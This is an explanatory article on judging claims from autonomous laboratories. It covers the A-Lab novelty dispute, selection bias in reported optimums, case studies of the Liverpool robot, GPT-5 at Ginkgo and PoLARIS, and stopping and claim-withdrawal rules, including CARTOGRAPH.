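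Leeman and colleagues accept that three of the 58 targets (5%) were made: MnAgO₂, Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ and CaFe₂P₂O₉. They find only the evidence for CaFe₂P₂O₉ fully convincing, and people had to finish Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ by heating it to a higher temperature. Their own table suggests that a fourth target, MgTi₄(PO₄)₆, was also made. They mark it as correctly identified but known since 1993.

Even CaFe₂P₂O₉ was no longer new when the A-Lab paper came out, because mineralogists had described it as a natural mineral in 2023. The A-Lab team says the mineralogists' description appeared after the team had submitted its paper. For this compound, the verdict that A-Lab made nothing new therefore depends on judging novelty by the publication date rather than the submission date.

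### What the correction changed

In the January 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues withdrew the suggestion that the compounds were new to science. They write that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science", and that readers could misinterpret the original wording. This explanation is generous to the paper, because its original title contained the words "novel materials", which the correction changed to "inorganic materials".

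The team also reports that its manual analysis upheld 36 of A-Lab's 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. The team removed one further compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because the training data had included it by mistake, so it wasn't new even to A-Lab. The critics had already pointed out that researchers described the same composition in 1970.

For the re-analysis, the team checked whether any known phase other than the target could explain the peaks and, if so, compared the fits. Szymanski and colleagues report that for each of the 36 upheld compounds, only a fit that included the target was satisfactory. The other four are "inconclusive" because diffraction could not distinguish the target from known phases with similar patterns, so A-Lab may still have made some of them.

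The new fits are better evidence than the automated ones because reviewers for *Nature* assessed them. But the same team did the analysis, using the 2023 scans. The corrected paper describes no direct measurement of these compounds' composition. The team estimated the composition of suspected mixed crystals from the size of their repeating units, as in the calculation for Mg₃NiO₄.

### Reconciling the counts

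The different totals mostly reflect different rules about which compounds to include.

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 41 of 58 | Targets that the 2023 paper reported as made by A-Lab without human help |
| 43 of 58 | The same 41, plus two that people finished by hand |
| 36 of 58 | The critique's list of full successes: the 43 minus seven with less than 50% of the target |
| 40 of 57 | The original 41 minus Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ |
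| 36 of 57 | The 40 minus the four inconclusive compounds |
| 38 of 57 | The corrected 36, plus the two that people finished by hand |

The number 36 therefore refers to two different sets. The critique's set includes Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ and the two compounds finished by hand, all three of which are missing from the corrected set. The corrected set includes at least three compounds that the critique lists only as partial successes, since the team upheld 36 of the 40 claims it re-examined and only 33 of those 40 were full successes by the 2023 classification.

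Finding a compound in a powder is a weaker result than making it the main product, and Szymanski and colleagues state that an upheld success doesn't necessarily mean high purity.

Leeman and colleagues give a success rate of 78% with human help, but 43 of 58 is 74%. Since 43 of 55 is 78%, the original paper probably excluded three targets with doubtful calculations, as the corrected version does to reach 70%. The summary line on the PubMed Central copy of the corrected paper still gives the old count of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets, so a reader could quote the wrong figure.

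### Present but not new

The two sides can agree about what is in a vial and still disagree about whether the experiment succeeded. If the vial for MgTi₂NiO₆ contains the known disordered compound, the experiment is a success under the A-Lab team's rule, but Leeman and colleagues count it as a failure because the predicted compound was ordered.

There is a reasonable case for each rule. The A-Lab team wanted to know whether robots could make compounds that calculations predict to be stable. For that purpose, an ordered entry can stand in for whichever version forms, ordered or disordered. Leeman and colleagues reply that the two versions are different materials, because ordering can change magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. A laboratory that wanted a material for its predicted properties would need to know which version it had.

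The A-Lab team's rule is adequate for testing recipes, but it can't support a claim of novelty, because the disordered version is often the one that chemists already know. The re-analysis could show that all 40 targets were present without showing that any of them was new, so it does not refute the critics on novelty.

The team's corrected supplement largely supports the critics on this point. For each target, it lists an earlier report of the same or a closely related material, if the team found one. Counting its entries gives this comparison:

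| Earlier report | Listed as made | Listed as failed | Share made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 38 | 6 | 86% |
| Not found | 4 | 9 | 31% |

The 42 compounds listed as made include the four inconclusive ones and the two that people finished by hand. Reports of related materials also vary in how closely those materials match the target. Even so, A-Lab did much better with materials close to ones that somebody had already made. This makes sense because its first recipes came from analogies with known compounds, and an earlier synthesis is good evidence that a compound can exist. The overall success rate is therefore a poor guide to how A-Lab would do with compounds that have no precedent.

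Five of A-Lab's targets were lead antimony oxides closely related to Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used. Chemists had already described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s.

The best candidates for new compounds are the four listed as made and not previously reported: CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. Leeman and colleagues considered the original fits for the last three too poor to be evidence of anything. The calculated pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate, so diffraction alone can't show whether calcium entered the crystal, but measuring the composition of individual grains could. The manual fits may have strengthened the evidence for some of the four compounds, so A-Lab may have made a new one, but nobody has shown this conclusively.

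A laboratory could make a compound with the right composition and still be wrong to report the predicted structure. Leeman and colleagues cite a study from outside the dispute, by Yamamoto and colleagues, of Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇, one of A-Lab's targets. It found that the atoms stack differently from the Materials Project's prediction.

### Which errors were visible in the plots

Anyone who knows how to read a diffraction plot could have caught many of the poor fits. To recognise the other errors, a reader had to compare the results with the original prediction or know earlier work.

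| Error | Cases among the 36 | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor fit | 18 | Looking at the plot for unexplained or missing peaks |
| Different structure from the prediction | 8 | Comparing the fitted structure with the database entry |
| No evidence of order | 24 | Knowing that a disordered version exists, then testing both |
| Compound already known | 3 | Searching the literature |

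The cases add up to more than 36 because some compounds have several errors. Of the 35 compounds with at least one error, 17 are not marked as having a poor fit. Someone who checked only fit quality would probably have accepted most of these 17.

Changing the structural model can make a wrong claim look better. If the model for Mg₃NiO₄ has its metals mixed, it no longer predicts the peak near 21.1°, so the plot doesn't reveal that the measured pattern lacks this peak. To see that, a reader would have to plot the original prediction as well. The same applies to Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, one of the partial successes. Its predicted ordered form should have a very strong peak at 17.9°, which the measured pattern lacks.

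Having people in the process did not prevent the errors. The team's methods called for manual analysis of poor fits, people chose the disordered structures, and the paper passed peer review. The later re-analysis was more demanding because it tested other known phases against each pattern.

A-Lab's novelty filters could also miss known compounds. The team removed compositions that appeared in its chosen sources, but chemists often describe a series of compounds with one formula. For example, a 1990 paper on pigments covers the series Co₂₋ₓCaₓP₄O₁₂. At *x* = 1, this becomes CaCoP₄O₁₂, which is A-Lab's target CaCo(PO₃)₄ written differently. A simple search for the target's formula would miss it. Software could catch such cases by calculating the compositions that each series covers and referring close matches to a chemist before the laboratory calls a target new.

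## Checking that a reported best result is the best

Many autonomous laboratories look for a better way to do something people can already do, such as making a known protein more cheaply. They report an optimum, the combination of settings with the highest score. Even when the product's identity is not in doubt, the reported score can overstate how well those settings work, and another combination may work just as well.

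### How software chooses the next experiment

Researchers call the statistical model in Bayesian optimisation a surrogate model. Suppose a laboratory has measured a reaction's yield at 60, 80 and 100 °C and found 50%, 70% and 62%. The model might predict 72% ± 2 at 85 °C, close to the existing data, and 60% ± 15 at 130 °C, where it has none. One common rule adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction:

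priority = predicted yield + κ × uncertainty

If κ is 1, 85 °C has a priority of 74 and 130 °C has a priority of 75, so the laboratory tries 130 °C. If κ is 0.5, the priorities are 73 and 67.5, so it tries 85 °C. The laboratory then adds the new result to the data and refits the model.

Under this rule, the lab runs more experiments on recipes similar to those that scored well early, including those that scored well by luck. The similar recipes usually won't match a lucky reading, so the model will lower its prediction for the original recipe. But the lucky reading stays in the log and may still be the highest number there.

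A report that calls a recipe "the best" may mean only that it had the highest reading of all the recipes tested, which readers can check in the log. Calling it the best in the search space is a much stronger claim, because that covers every combination the laboratory could have tried. Ten ingredients at five possible amounts each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. A laboratory that tests 700 of them has covered about 0.007%, and its claim about the rest depends on the model. A claim that the recipe beats existing practice needs a comparison with the method people use now, which may not be among the tested recipes.

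### Why the highest reading is usually too high

Suppose that a laboratory tests 100 formulations once each, that all of them have a true value of 100, and that the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 5. Some readings will be too high and some too low, and the laboratory will pick the highest. The largest of 100 random draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean:

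expected best reading = 100 + 2.5 × 5 = 112.5

The laboratory would report an improvement of 12.5% although all the formulations are identical. This is the selection effect, and it grows with the number of formulations:

| Formulations tested | Best single reading | Best average of four readings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107.7 | 103.8 |
| 100 | 112.5 | 106.3 |
| 1,000 | 116.2 | 108.1 |
| 10,000 | 119.3 | 109.6 |

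Four replicates halve the error but don't remove it. A faster laboratory therefore needs better measurements, or it will report larger false gains.

Real formulations do differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If the true values and the noise both follow normal distributions, the expected true value of a formulation is

average + (reading − average) × *s*²_true / (*s*²_true + *s*²_noise)

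If both standard deviations are 5, the fraction is one half. The best of 100 readings then averages 117.7, but the true value of the formulation that produced it averages 108.9.

The remedy is to remake the winning formulation and measure it again. In the first example, the winner scored high by chance, so five fresh repeats will average near 100, with a standard error of 5/√5, or 2.2. This average has to exclude the original reading, which would raise the expected result to 102.1. The repeats also have to start from newly mixed ingredients, because measuring the same vial five times tests only the instrument.

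The laboratory should repeat a reference formulation in the same runs. If the instrument reads 4% high that day, it will read high for both, and the comparison will still be fair. With *n* repeats of each, and a noise standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

σ × √(2/*n*)

Suppose repeat measurements of a candidate have a standard deviation σ of 5. If two candidates are each measured five times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 3.2, so a lead of less than about 6 could easily be noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ at the usual 5% significance level, a laboratory needs about 16 × (σ/δ)² repeats of each candidate. That means four repeats for a gain of 10 and 16 for a gain of 5.

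### The mobile robotic chemist and its baseline

*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot at the University of Liverpool that moved between ordinary laboratory instruments to search for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. The solid catalyst was a polymer called P10. The other ingredients included dyes, a surfactant, a base and L-cysteine, an amino acid that supplies electrons and is used up. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days, varying ten quantities, and Burger and colleagues report mixtures six times as active as the initial ones.

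Noise can't explain a gain of that size. Two samples in every batch of 16 were controls that contained only P10 and L-cysteine. Their average rate was 670 µmol of hydrogen per gram of catalyst per hour, with a standard deviation of 61, or 9%. If the robot had tested 600 mixtures identical to the controls, the best reading would have been only about 28% above the average.

The team also retested the best mixture by hand, alongside a control, under a lamp that imitates sunlight. It measured 5,448 µmol per gram per hour for the mixture and 968 for the control, a ratio of 5.6, compared with 6.3 in the robot's search. The retest seems to rest on one measurement of each, which is enough for a gain this large but would not be enough for a gain of 10%.

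The gain looks larger against the L-cysteine baseline than it would against triethanolamine, the petrochemical that usually supplies the electrons. The control in the manual test contained 10 g of L-cysteine per litre, while the best mixture contained 40 g, plus a base and a silicate. L-cysteine had also been a weaker starting point than triethanolamine. In nine batches that the team ran to test the robot, triethanolamine gave about 3,570 µmol per gram per hour. The best new mixture gave about 6.3 × 670, or 4,220, which is only 18% more. In a separate timed experiment, triethanolamine gave 2,092, which would make the new mixture about twice as active. Only a side-by-side test could show which comparison is more accurate.

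Burger and colleagues tested how reliably the software finds an optimum by fitting a regression model to the robot's data and running 100 virtual searches on it from random starting points. On average, a search needed 161 experiments to come within 5% of the model's maximum. This shows that the search works well if the model is accurate. It can't show that the robot found the best mixture in the whole space, because the model was fitted to the robot's data and may lack a peak in a region the robot hardly visited.

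### GPT-5 and the cost of a protein

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* announced a 40% reduction in the cost of making a protein at Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in lysate, the liquid from broken-open bacteria, instead of in living cells. The test protein glows green, and its brightness shows how much has formed. In place of a surrogate model, GPT-5 read the results and designed the next plates of recipes.

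*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports 480 plates and 29,527 different recipes in six rounds over six months, but the recipe counts for each round add up to 28,008. A larger total of 36,000 recipes comes from a count of more than 580 plates. Each plate held 78 recipes, with four replicates of each.

The replicates on a typical plate varied by 17%, so an average of four had a standard error of about 8.5%. If all 29,527 recipes had been equally good, the best average would still have been about 35% too high by chance, so the screening results alone would have been poor evidence for a gain of a few tens of percent. But the team retested top recipes in larger wells and, by hand, in small tubes, with four replicates of each. The published cost figures come from the tubes.

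The baseline was a recipe that Olsen and colleagues published in 2025. Ginkgo and OpenAI took its yield and cost from that publication, and their report describes no run in which they made it alongside their own. They did use the same prices for ingredients and the same kind of tube. The cost per litre can be split approximately from the published figures:

| | Published recipe | Cheapest new recipe |
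|---|---|---|
| Protein per litre | 2.4 g | 3.04 g |
| Lysate and DNA, per litre | $1,530 | $1,200 |
| Other ingredients, per litre | $145 | $80 |
| Total per litre | $1,676 | $1,283 |
| Cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 |

More than four fifths of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA. Machines added a standard amount of both to every well, so people apparently chose these amounts. GPT-5 contributed by finding recipes that still made plenty of protein. Without the higher yield, the cost per gram would have fallen by only about 23%.

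People changed other things during the campaign. They adjusted stock solutions after the first round, when GPT-5 noted large differences between replicates, and bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. After the third round, they introduced a new DNA design and a better way of preparing lysate, and then gave GPT-5 internet access, software tools, more data and the paper by Olsen and colleagues. Performance jumped in the fourth round, but nobody can say how much each change contributed. The new lysate might have improved the published recipe too. Testing that recipe with Ginkgo's lysate and DNA, in the same runs as the winning recipe, would have shown how much of the gain came from the change in recipe.

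There is better evidence that the new recipes are cheap than that any one of them is the cheapest. The six published recipes average $443 per gram, more than a third below the baseline. The three cheapest cost $422, $425 and $430 per gram in tubes, but their protein yields have standard errors of 3% to 5%, so they are effectively tied. The order also depends on the container. The $422 recipe made 3.04 g/L in tubes but only 0.29 g/L in the small wells, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid. That was the lowest yield of the six in the wells, where the $430 recipe made 0.72 g/L.

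The optimum also applies to only one protein. When the team used one of the six recipes to make twelve other proteins, nine were detectable and only six reached levels visible on a gel.

Testing GPT-5's explanations requires separate controls. In the last round, reactions with spermidine, a small molecule that may stabilise RNA, had a median yield of 0.253 g/L, compared with 0.131 g/L without it. But GPT-5 chose which recipes received spermidine, and it may have added it mainly to recipes that were already good. The two cheapest recipes contain no added spermidine. A fair test would compare the same recipe with and without spermidine. The team agrees that such explanations need further experiments.

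### PoLARIS and the measures a laboratory should report

PoLARIS, at North Carolina State University, makes lead-free nanoplatelets, which are light-emitting crystal sheets a few billionths of a metre thick. Each recipe runs in a tiny droplet that flows through the reactor and is measured automatically. NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* reports that people chose the ingredients and the goal of brightest emission. PoLARIS then ran 120 experiments in 12 hours and identified the "best-in-class" nanoplatelets from billions of possible recipes.

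The release supports a claim that brightness improved during the campaign, but readers can't judge the "best-in-class" claim because it gives no brightness figures, number of repeats or competing material. PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in a space of billions of possibilities, so "best-in-class" can't mean that it tested most of the alternatives.

Milad Abolhasani, the corresponding author of the PoLARIS paper, had earlier proposed with colleagues a set of measures that would make such claims easier to compare. Lab Manager's *Do AI-Driven Chemistry Labs Actually Work?* lists seven, and the published reports supply many of the values:

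| Measure | Mobile robotic chemist | GPT-5 with Ginkgo | PoLARIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of autonomy | People restocked materials | People also changed ingredients, lysate and DNA | People chose ingredients and goal |
| Operational lifetime | Eight-day search | Six months, with human changes | One 12-hour campaign |
| Throughput | 86 samples a day | 480 plates in six months | 10 experiments an hour |
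| Experimental precision | 3% in test batches, 9% in controls during the search | 17% within a typical plate | Not in the release |
| Material usage | 5 mL per sample | 20 µL per reaction | One droplet per recipe |
| Accessible parameter space | Ten variables | Dozens of possible ingredients | Billions of recipes |
| Optimisation efficiency | 161 experiments in virtual searches | No comparison with random recipes | Not in the release |

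A laboratory's lifetime is most informative when reported as the longest run it has actually completed, with every human intervention listed. Precision is best reported with throughput because each can come at the other's expense. Canty, Bennett and colleagues point out in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that precision can strongly affect how many experiments a laboratory needs to reach its goal.

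Optimisation efficiency compares the software with a baseline such as random search. Random search is a stronger competitor than it sounds. If a laboratory tests *n* random recipes, the chance that at least one is among the best 1% is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance that at least one of 120 random recipes is in the best 1% is 70%, and for 300 it is 95%. In a space of billions, the best 1% includes tens of millions of recipes, and some may be much better than others, so good software can do much better than random choice. Testing whether it does requires comparing its best recipe with the best of an equal number of random recipes. The normalised advantage that Boiko and colleagues used for Coscientist gives a single random choice an average score of zero, but the best of 20 random choices would usually score well above zero.

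Both searches should run several times, since either can find a good result by chance, and the best result from each needs new repeat measurements. In the Ginkgo campaign's rounds labelled "random", the team chose at random among designs that GPT-5 had written, so those rounds don't show how well random recipes would have done.

### When drift looks like progress

In a closed loop, later experiments use different recipes from earlier ones, so anything that slowly raises the readings will seem to come from better recipes. A lamp may get brighter as it warms up, or a detector may become more sensitive. In this invented example, readings rise by three points per batch for such a reason:

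| Batch | Best new recipe | Reference sample | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 104 | 103 | 1 |
| 3 | 107 | 106 | 1 |
| 4 | 110 | 109 | 1 |

Results for the new recipes and the reference both rose by nine points, so the recipes haven't improved. Without the reference, the rise would look like an improvement.

The Liverpool team's 82 control measurements served this purpose. Given their scatter, a change of more than about 4% between the first and second halves of the search would probably have been noticeable. The team also reports that the readings followed a normal distribution, but this is little evidence about drift because the test doesn't take their order into account. The supplement's plot of the controls over time is more useful.

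A control can reveal only problems that affect it. The Liverpool controls contained no base, dye or silicate, so they wouldn't have shown a change in those stock solutions. The team bubbled nitrogen through its stocks to slow oxidation. A laboratory can also repeat a few early recipes at the end of a campaign, which tests all their ingredients again.

Small differences between batches matter even without a steady trend. In the nine identical batches with triethanolamine, the batch averages ranged from 17.24 to 18.25 µmol of hydrogen. These averages varied about twice as much as the scatter within the batches would explain. Repeats in the same batch therefore share some of their error, so a reported best result needs repeats in several batches.

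At Ginkgo, each plate included purified green protein at 15 known concentrations, which corrects for changes in the fluorescence reader but not for differences in how long each reaction ran. The planned time was 20 hours, but some plates waited up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy, and others ran for six hours with shaking. Comparing recipes on the same plate avoids this problem, and the positive control on each plate can help reveal it.

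Contamination tends to produce a jump in the measured results. If catalyst gets into a bottle of water, every later mixture made with that water may look better. A blank contains everything except the catalyst and should give no signal, so a signal from it reveals the contamination.

Carry-over happens when some of one sample remains in the equipment and enters the next. If 2% carries over, a sample that reads 1,000 will add 20 to the next reading. Optimisation makes this worse, because the software tends to run its most promising recipes close together, and each can raise the next one's reading. Running a blank right after a strong sample checks for carry-over. Any system that sends many samples through the same tubing needs this test.

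Randomising the order of the samples within a batch keeps drift and carry-over from consistently favouring one recipe. If a laboratory runs ten samples of recipe A and then ten of recipe B while the readings drift up by one point per sample, the drift alone will raise B's average ten points above A's. In random order, both recipes are measured early and late in the batch, so most of the drift becomes ordinary scatter. Laboratories should also randomise the samples' positions on a plate, because wells at the edge can dry out faster.

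A closed loop can randomise the order of experiments within each batch but not across the whole campaign, because each batch depends on the results of the previous one. It can also include the same reference in every batch and reserve a final round to run the best candidate, the reference and the current standard method in random order. The size of the gain should be estimated from that final round.

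## Setting conditions for stopping and withdrawing a claim

A laboratory has to end its search before it can run a final round on its best candidate. A closed loop will keep running experiments for as long as its code allows. It can also stop too soon, as A-Lab does if its software misidentifies another compound as the target. The laboratory should write down its conditions for stopping before the first run, because people are tempted to stop when the results happen to look good. It should also write down what would make it withdraw a claim.

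### Five reasons to stop

| Reason | What triggers the stop | Who or what acts | What the laboratory can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Temperature, pressure or gas passes a limit | A switch that works without the agent, or anyone present; a person restarts | Nothing about the chemistry |
| Spent budget | Money, time or material runs out | Control software; whoever pays may extend it | The best result so far |
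| Too little left to gain | No experiment is likely to repay its cost | The optimiser, once someone has checked its uncertainties | The model expects no worthwhile improvement |
| Question answered | A test planned in advance reaches its limit | Analysis code; a person approves the claim | The tested claim, with its error rate |
| No available explanation fits | The mismatch with the data passes a limit | Software withholds the claim; an expert investigates | The data are faulty or an explanation is missing |

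Stopping an experiment because it is dangerous requires less evidence than stopping it for any other reason. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning clinical trials, notes that the criteria for stopping because of harm often differ from those for benefit and may not include a statistical test. Similarly, a laboratory should turn off an overheating furnace without waiting for a statistically significant result.

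*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) includes danger in the formula for choosing the next experiment. In simplified form, the formula is

score = expected usefulness + η × information − λ × cost − κ × risk

The weights η, λ and κ determine how much each term counts. A weighted score is a good way to choose between two acceptable experiments, but it lets a large benefit outweigh a serious risk. If the risk lowers the score by 5 and the expected usefulness raises it by 12, the experiment may still run. A laboratory therefore also needs limits that no score can override.

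Running out of budget does not show whether a compound can be made. If A-Lab stops because it has no recipes left to try, the log should record that reason, because a later reader could take "failed" to mean that nobody can make the compound.

### Deciding that too little is left to gain

Suppose that *f*\* is the best yield so far and that the optimiser's model predicts a yield of μ, with uncertainty σ, for an untried recipe. The expected improvement is the average amount by which the recipe would beat *f*\*, counting zero when it falls short:

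EI = (μ − *f*\*)Φ(*z*) + σφ(*z*), where *z* = (μ − *f*\*)/σ

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*. A recipe can have a high expected improvement because its predicted yield is high or because that prediction is very uncertain.

The laboratory stops when no untried recipe has an expected improvement above a cutoff, say one percentage point. If the most promising recipe has μ = *f*\*, then *z* is 0, the first term disappears and EI is about 0.4σ:

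| Uncertainty σ | Expected improvement | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2, as an overconfident model claims | 0.8 | Stop |
| 6, the correct value | 2.4 | Continue |

An overconfident model can end a search too early, and the log will show only that the expected improvement fell below the cutoff. Someone should therefore compare the model's earlier predictions with the readings that followed. If its predictions typically had an uncertainty of 2 but were off by 6, and measurement noise doesn't explain the difference, the laboratory shouldn't trust the model's signal to stop.

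A measurement that is too high by chance can also end the search too early. Suppose that the best recipe's measured yield is 80% but its true yield is 74%, and that the model predicts 77% ± 3 for another recipe. The other recipe's expected improvement is 0.25 points over the measured yield, so the search stops, but it would be 3.25 points over the true yield. Repeating the best recipe before applying the stopping rule reduces this error.

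The cutoff should depend on what an experiment costs. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping when no candidate's expected improvement exceeds its cost, with both in the same units. If a laboratory would pay $500 for one percentage point of yield, a $500 experiment is worth running only if its expected improvement is more than one point, while a $100 experiment needs more than 0.2 points.

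Xie, Cai and colleagues prove that, when the software also chooses experiments by a matching rule, the expected shortfall plus the total cost is no worse than if the search had stopped after the first experiment. This modest guarantee assumes that the statistical model is right. It doesn't cover noisy measurements, which they leave for future work.

In tests on 35 machine-learning data sets, the rule ranked among the best three of seven stopping rules on 21 to 28 of them, depending on the cost and the method of choosing experiments. In another test, simpler rules did better on two of three data sets. One of these simpler rules stops when the best result hasn't improved for five trials. AutoDNA's agents stopped after just one lower yield.

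Early in a search, the model changes a lot with each new result and may briefly predict no further improvement. *Optimising Inflationary Features the Bayesian Way* (2021), a cosmology paper, notes that expected improvement usually falls during a search but can rise again after an unexpectedly good result. Xie, Cai and colleagues therefore don't let the search stop during the first 20 evaluations, and in harder problems they average the stopping signal over 20 evaluations. The Liverpool robot's 688-experiment search was long enough for this. A-Lab tried only about six recipes per target, so it would never have reached the end of the waiting period.

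Some systems use the probability of any improvement instead. *Stopping criteria for boosting automatic experimental design using real-time fMRI* (2015) proposed this for brain-imaging experiments in which software chose the next sights and sounds. This measure ignores the size of the gain. With a 5% cutoff, a search would continue for a 40% chance of gaining 0.1 points but stop despite a 4% chance of gaining 30 points.

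### Looking at the data more than once

To find out whether a new recipe beats the reference, a laboratory can keep adding repeats and test the difference after each batch. If it stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, it will report false gains much more than 5% of the time, because each test adds another chance of a false positive.

With five looks at separate sets of data, the false-positive rate would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Looks at accumulating data share most of their measurements, so the rate rises more slowly. *Sequential Analysis*, a statistics textbook chapter, gives these figures for equally spaced looks:

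| Looks at the 5% level | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 100 | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% |

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting clinical trials, puts the rate for five interim analyses closer to 19%. But a simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives 19% for ten looks, so 14% is the better figure for five.

In *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing*, Albers (2019) simulated researchers who test after every new pair of measurements. By 25 measurements per group, more than a quarter of them had found an effect that didn't exist. In one run, the difference became significant at 42 measurements per group and stopped being significant at 43. Albers also cites surveys in which 37% of ecologists and 51% of evolutionary biologists admitted to collecting data this way at least once. A closed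 loop programmed to stop as soon as a result is significant will collect data this way in every experiment.

One remedy is to plan the looks at the data in advance and use a stricter significance threshold at each. Under the Pocock rule, a laboratory that plans five looks tests each one at 1.58% instead of 5%, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming rule is much stricter at the start and allows 4.17% at the fifth look, so it suits a laboratory that wants to stop early only for a very clear result.

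The stricter limits require more data if the search runs to the end. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* reports that detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with 90% probability takes 168 measurements with a single test. With five looks under the Pocock rule, it takes up to 200, though the laboratory will often stop sooner.

If the robot's schedule is unpredictable, an alpha-spending rule can adjust the limits to when the interim analyses actually happen, but the decision to run an analysis must not depend on the results. Another method, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, updates the evidence after every measurement and stops the experiment when the evidence passes an upper or lower limit. Albers notes that few applied researchers use this method because the calculations are difficult. That is less of an obstacle for a laboratory that already runs on software.

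These corrections apply to one fixed comparison. If the loop changes the recipe between looks, it is no longer collecting data on the same question. If it compares ten recipes with the reference, it has to correct for the ten comparisons as well as the repeated looks.

Even with the right limits, stopping early tends to exaggerate the gain, because trials stop early when chance has helped. In one simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the true effect was 0.35 standard deviations, but the average estimate from the significant trials was 0.53. This is another reason to estimate the gain from a separate final round.

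### How CARTOGRAPH selects, resolves and refuses

Expected improvement and significance tests don't check whether the available explanations include the right one. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (Shah and Kartik, 2026) presents CARTOGRAPH, a program that adds this check to a closed loop.

The program needs a library of models. The main example uses three models of how a swallowed drug moves through the body. One treats the body as a single well-mixed compartment, another includes a delay in the drug's absorption, and the third adds a second compartment that exchanges the drug with the first compartment. The models differ in quantities such as the delay and the rate of exchange.

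**Select.** CARTOGRAPH calculates what each model predicts for every experiment on a menu. It also keeps track of which disputed quantities, or combinations of them, the past experiments could hardly measure. If all the blood samples came from the first hour, for example, they reveal much about the delay but little about the second compartment. The program then chooses the experiment that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. For a single disputed quantity with variance *v*, the score is

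score = *v* − 1/(1/*v* + *g*)

where *g* measures how much information the experiment gives about that quantity. If *v* is 4, an experiment with late samples and *g* = 1 scores 3.2, while one with early samples and *g* = 0.05 scores 0.67.

In 144 simulated trials with eight mechanisms, this rule found the best available experiment 65% of the time, compared with 2% for a rule that chose the experiment on which the models' predictions differed most. But expected information gain, an established measure, reached 63%, so CARTOGRAPH's ability to refuse is its more distinctive feature.

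CARTOGRAPH declares the question resolved when the experiments have covered every disputed quantity well enough. This means only that the experiments distinguish the models in its library from one another. The calculation uses the models' predictions for the chosen experiments and doesn't measure how well any model fits the results. If the drug follows a fourth mechanism, CARTOGRAPH can still declare the question resolved among the three models it has.

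**Refuse.** After each experiment, CARTOGRAPH fits every model to all the data and calculates a residual for the best fit:

ρ = (smallest mismatch between the data and any model) / (size of the data's main features)

For the drug models, the features include the highest concentration and the slope of the final decline. If ρ is above a threshold, δ, the program does not identify any model and withdraws any earlier identification.

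Shah and Kartik set δ at the 95th percentile of the residuals that correct models produce on starting data, so about 5% of checks on a correct model would give a false alarm. CARTOGRAPH checks ρ in every round, so the chance of at least one false alarm during a long run is higher than 5%, just as repeated significance tests produce more false positives.

An acceptable ρ isn't enough for an identification. The best model also has to lead the runner-up by a minimum gap in the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

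BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable quantities in the model, *n* is the number of data points and *L* is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. A lower value is better. The stated minimum gap is 2.0, which corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 between two models that were equally plausible beforehand. This gives three possible outcomes:

| Residual | Gap | Outcome |
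|---|---|---|
| Above δ | Any | Refuse, and revoke any identification |
| At or below δ | At least 2.0 | Identify the best model, provisionally |
| At or below δ | Below 2.0 | Stay undecided |

The published loop tests for "resolved" at the start of each round and ends if the test succeeds. If the starting data already separate the models, the loop ends without checking ρ. If it resolves the question later, it ends without collecting new data that could revoke the answer. A laboratory should therefore check ρ before it accepts "resolved", then run a few more experiments.

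### The drug-concentration test

Shah and Kartik tested refusal on four simulated scenarios. In three, the drug followed a mechanism outside the library: its removal from the body changed over time, its removal reached a maximum rate, or the gut reabsorbed it after it passed into the bile. The fourth was a control, in which the drug followed a slightly altered version of a model in the library.

CARTOGRAPH at first identified a library model in all four scenarios. It revoked the three wrong identifications in later rounds, after more data raised ρ above the 0.25 threshold. It kept the identification for the control in all five rounds.

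| Scenario | ρ | Gap | Reported result | Result under the stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal changes over time | 0.340 | 0.563 | Revoked | Refuse |
| Removal reaches a maximum rate | 0.260 | 0.774 | Revoked | Refuse |
| Gut absorbs the drug again | 0.325 | 0.606 | Revoked | Refuse |
| Control | 0.134 | 1.300 | Identified | Stay undecided |

The control's gap of 1.300 is below the stated minimum of 2.0, so CARTOGRAPH should have stayed undecided. The test may have used a lower minimum or none. With the stated minimum, the final results would have included three refusals but no successful identification, so they wouldn't have shown that the program can keep a correct claim while withdrawing wrong ones.

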